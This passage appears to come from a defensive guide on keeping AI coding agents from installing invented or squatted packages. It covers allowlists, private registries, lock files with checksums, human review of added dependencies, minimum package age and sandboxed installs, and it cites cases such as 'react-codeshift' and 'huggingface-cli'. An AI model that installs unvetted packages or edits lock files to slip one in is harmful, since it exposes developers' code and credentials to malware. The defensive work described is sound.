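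A team can keep a list of approved packages and block everything else. A stricter option is to keep the approved packages in a private registry and block the agent's access to public ones. This stops both unregistered names and registered fakes, wherever the agent got them. Somebody has to handle requests for new packages, which will slow down exploratory work more than the maintenance of an existing product. A rule that blocked only `npm install` would have missed the invented package `react-codeshift`, so the rule also has to cover `npx`, which can download a package and run it in one step.

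A lock file records the exact version of every package in a project, including the packages that other packages need, usually with a checksum for each. The command `npm ci` installs only what the lock file lists and stops if the list doesn't match the project's declared dependencies. For Python, `pip install --require-hashes` rejects any file whose checksum isn't on record. Automated builds should use these commands so that they can't install unlisted packages. However, a lock file offers no protection if the agent can change it, because the agent can add a fake package to the list. A person should therefore review every change that adds a package.

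If a package isn't on the approved list, the reviewer should first compare the agent's install command with the one on the official website of the project the agent was trying to install. This would have exposed `huggingface-cli` at once. The reviewer can then check the registry page to see who published the package, what else they have published and when the first version appeared.

The right minimum age for a package depends on the purpose of the rule. Churilov found that people registered the unpublished names between 13 and 153 days after 30 April, so on 7 November the packages were between 38 and 178 days old. On that date, a minimum age of 30 days would have let them all through, and a minimum of six months would have blocked them all. A short wait is still worthwhile because it gives registries and security companies time to find and remove malware. Download counts and mentions in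 repositories are poor guides, since Lanyado's empty package had thousands of downloads and hundreds of repositories mentioned `react-codeshift` before it existed.

Developers should first install any new package in a container or virtual machine that holds no passwords, access keys or private code and has as little network access as possible. `--ignore-scripts` keeps npm from running a package's installation scripts, and `--only-binary :all:` keeps pip from building packages from source. Some legitimate packages won't install under these settings. Malicious code can also run when a program imports the package, so later tests should run in the same isolated environment.
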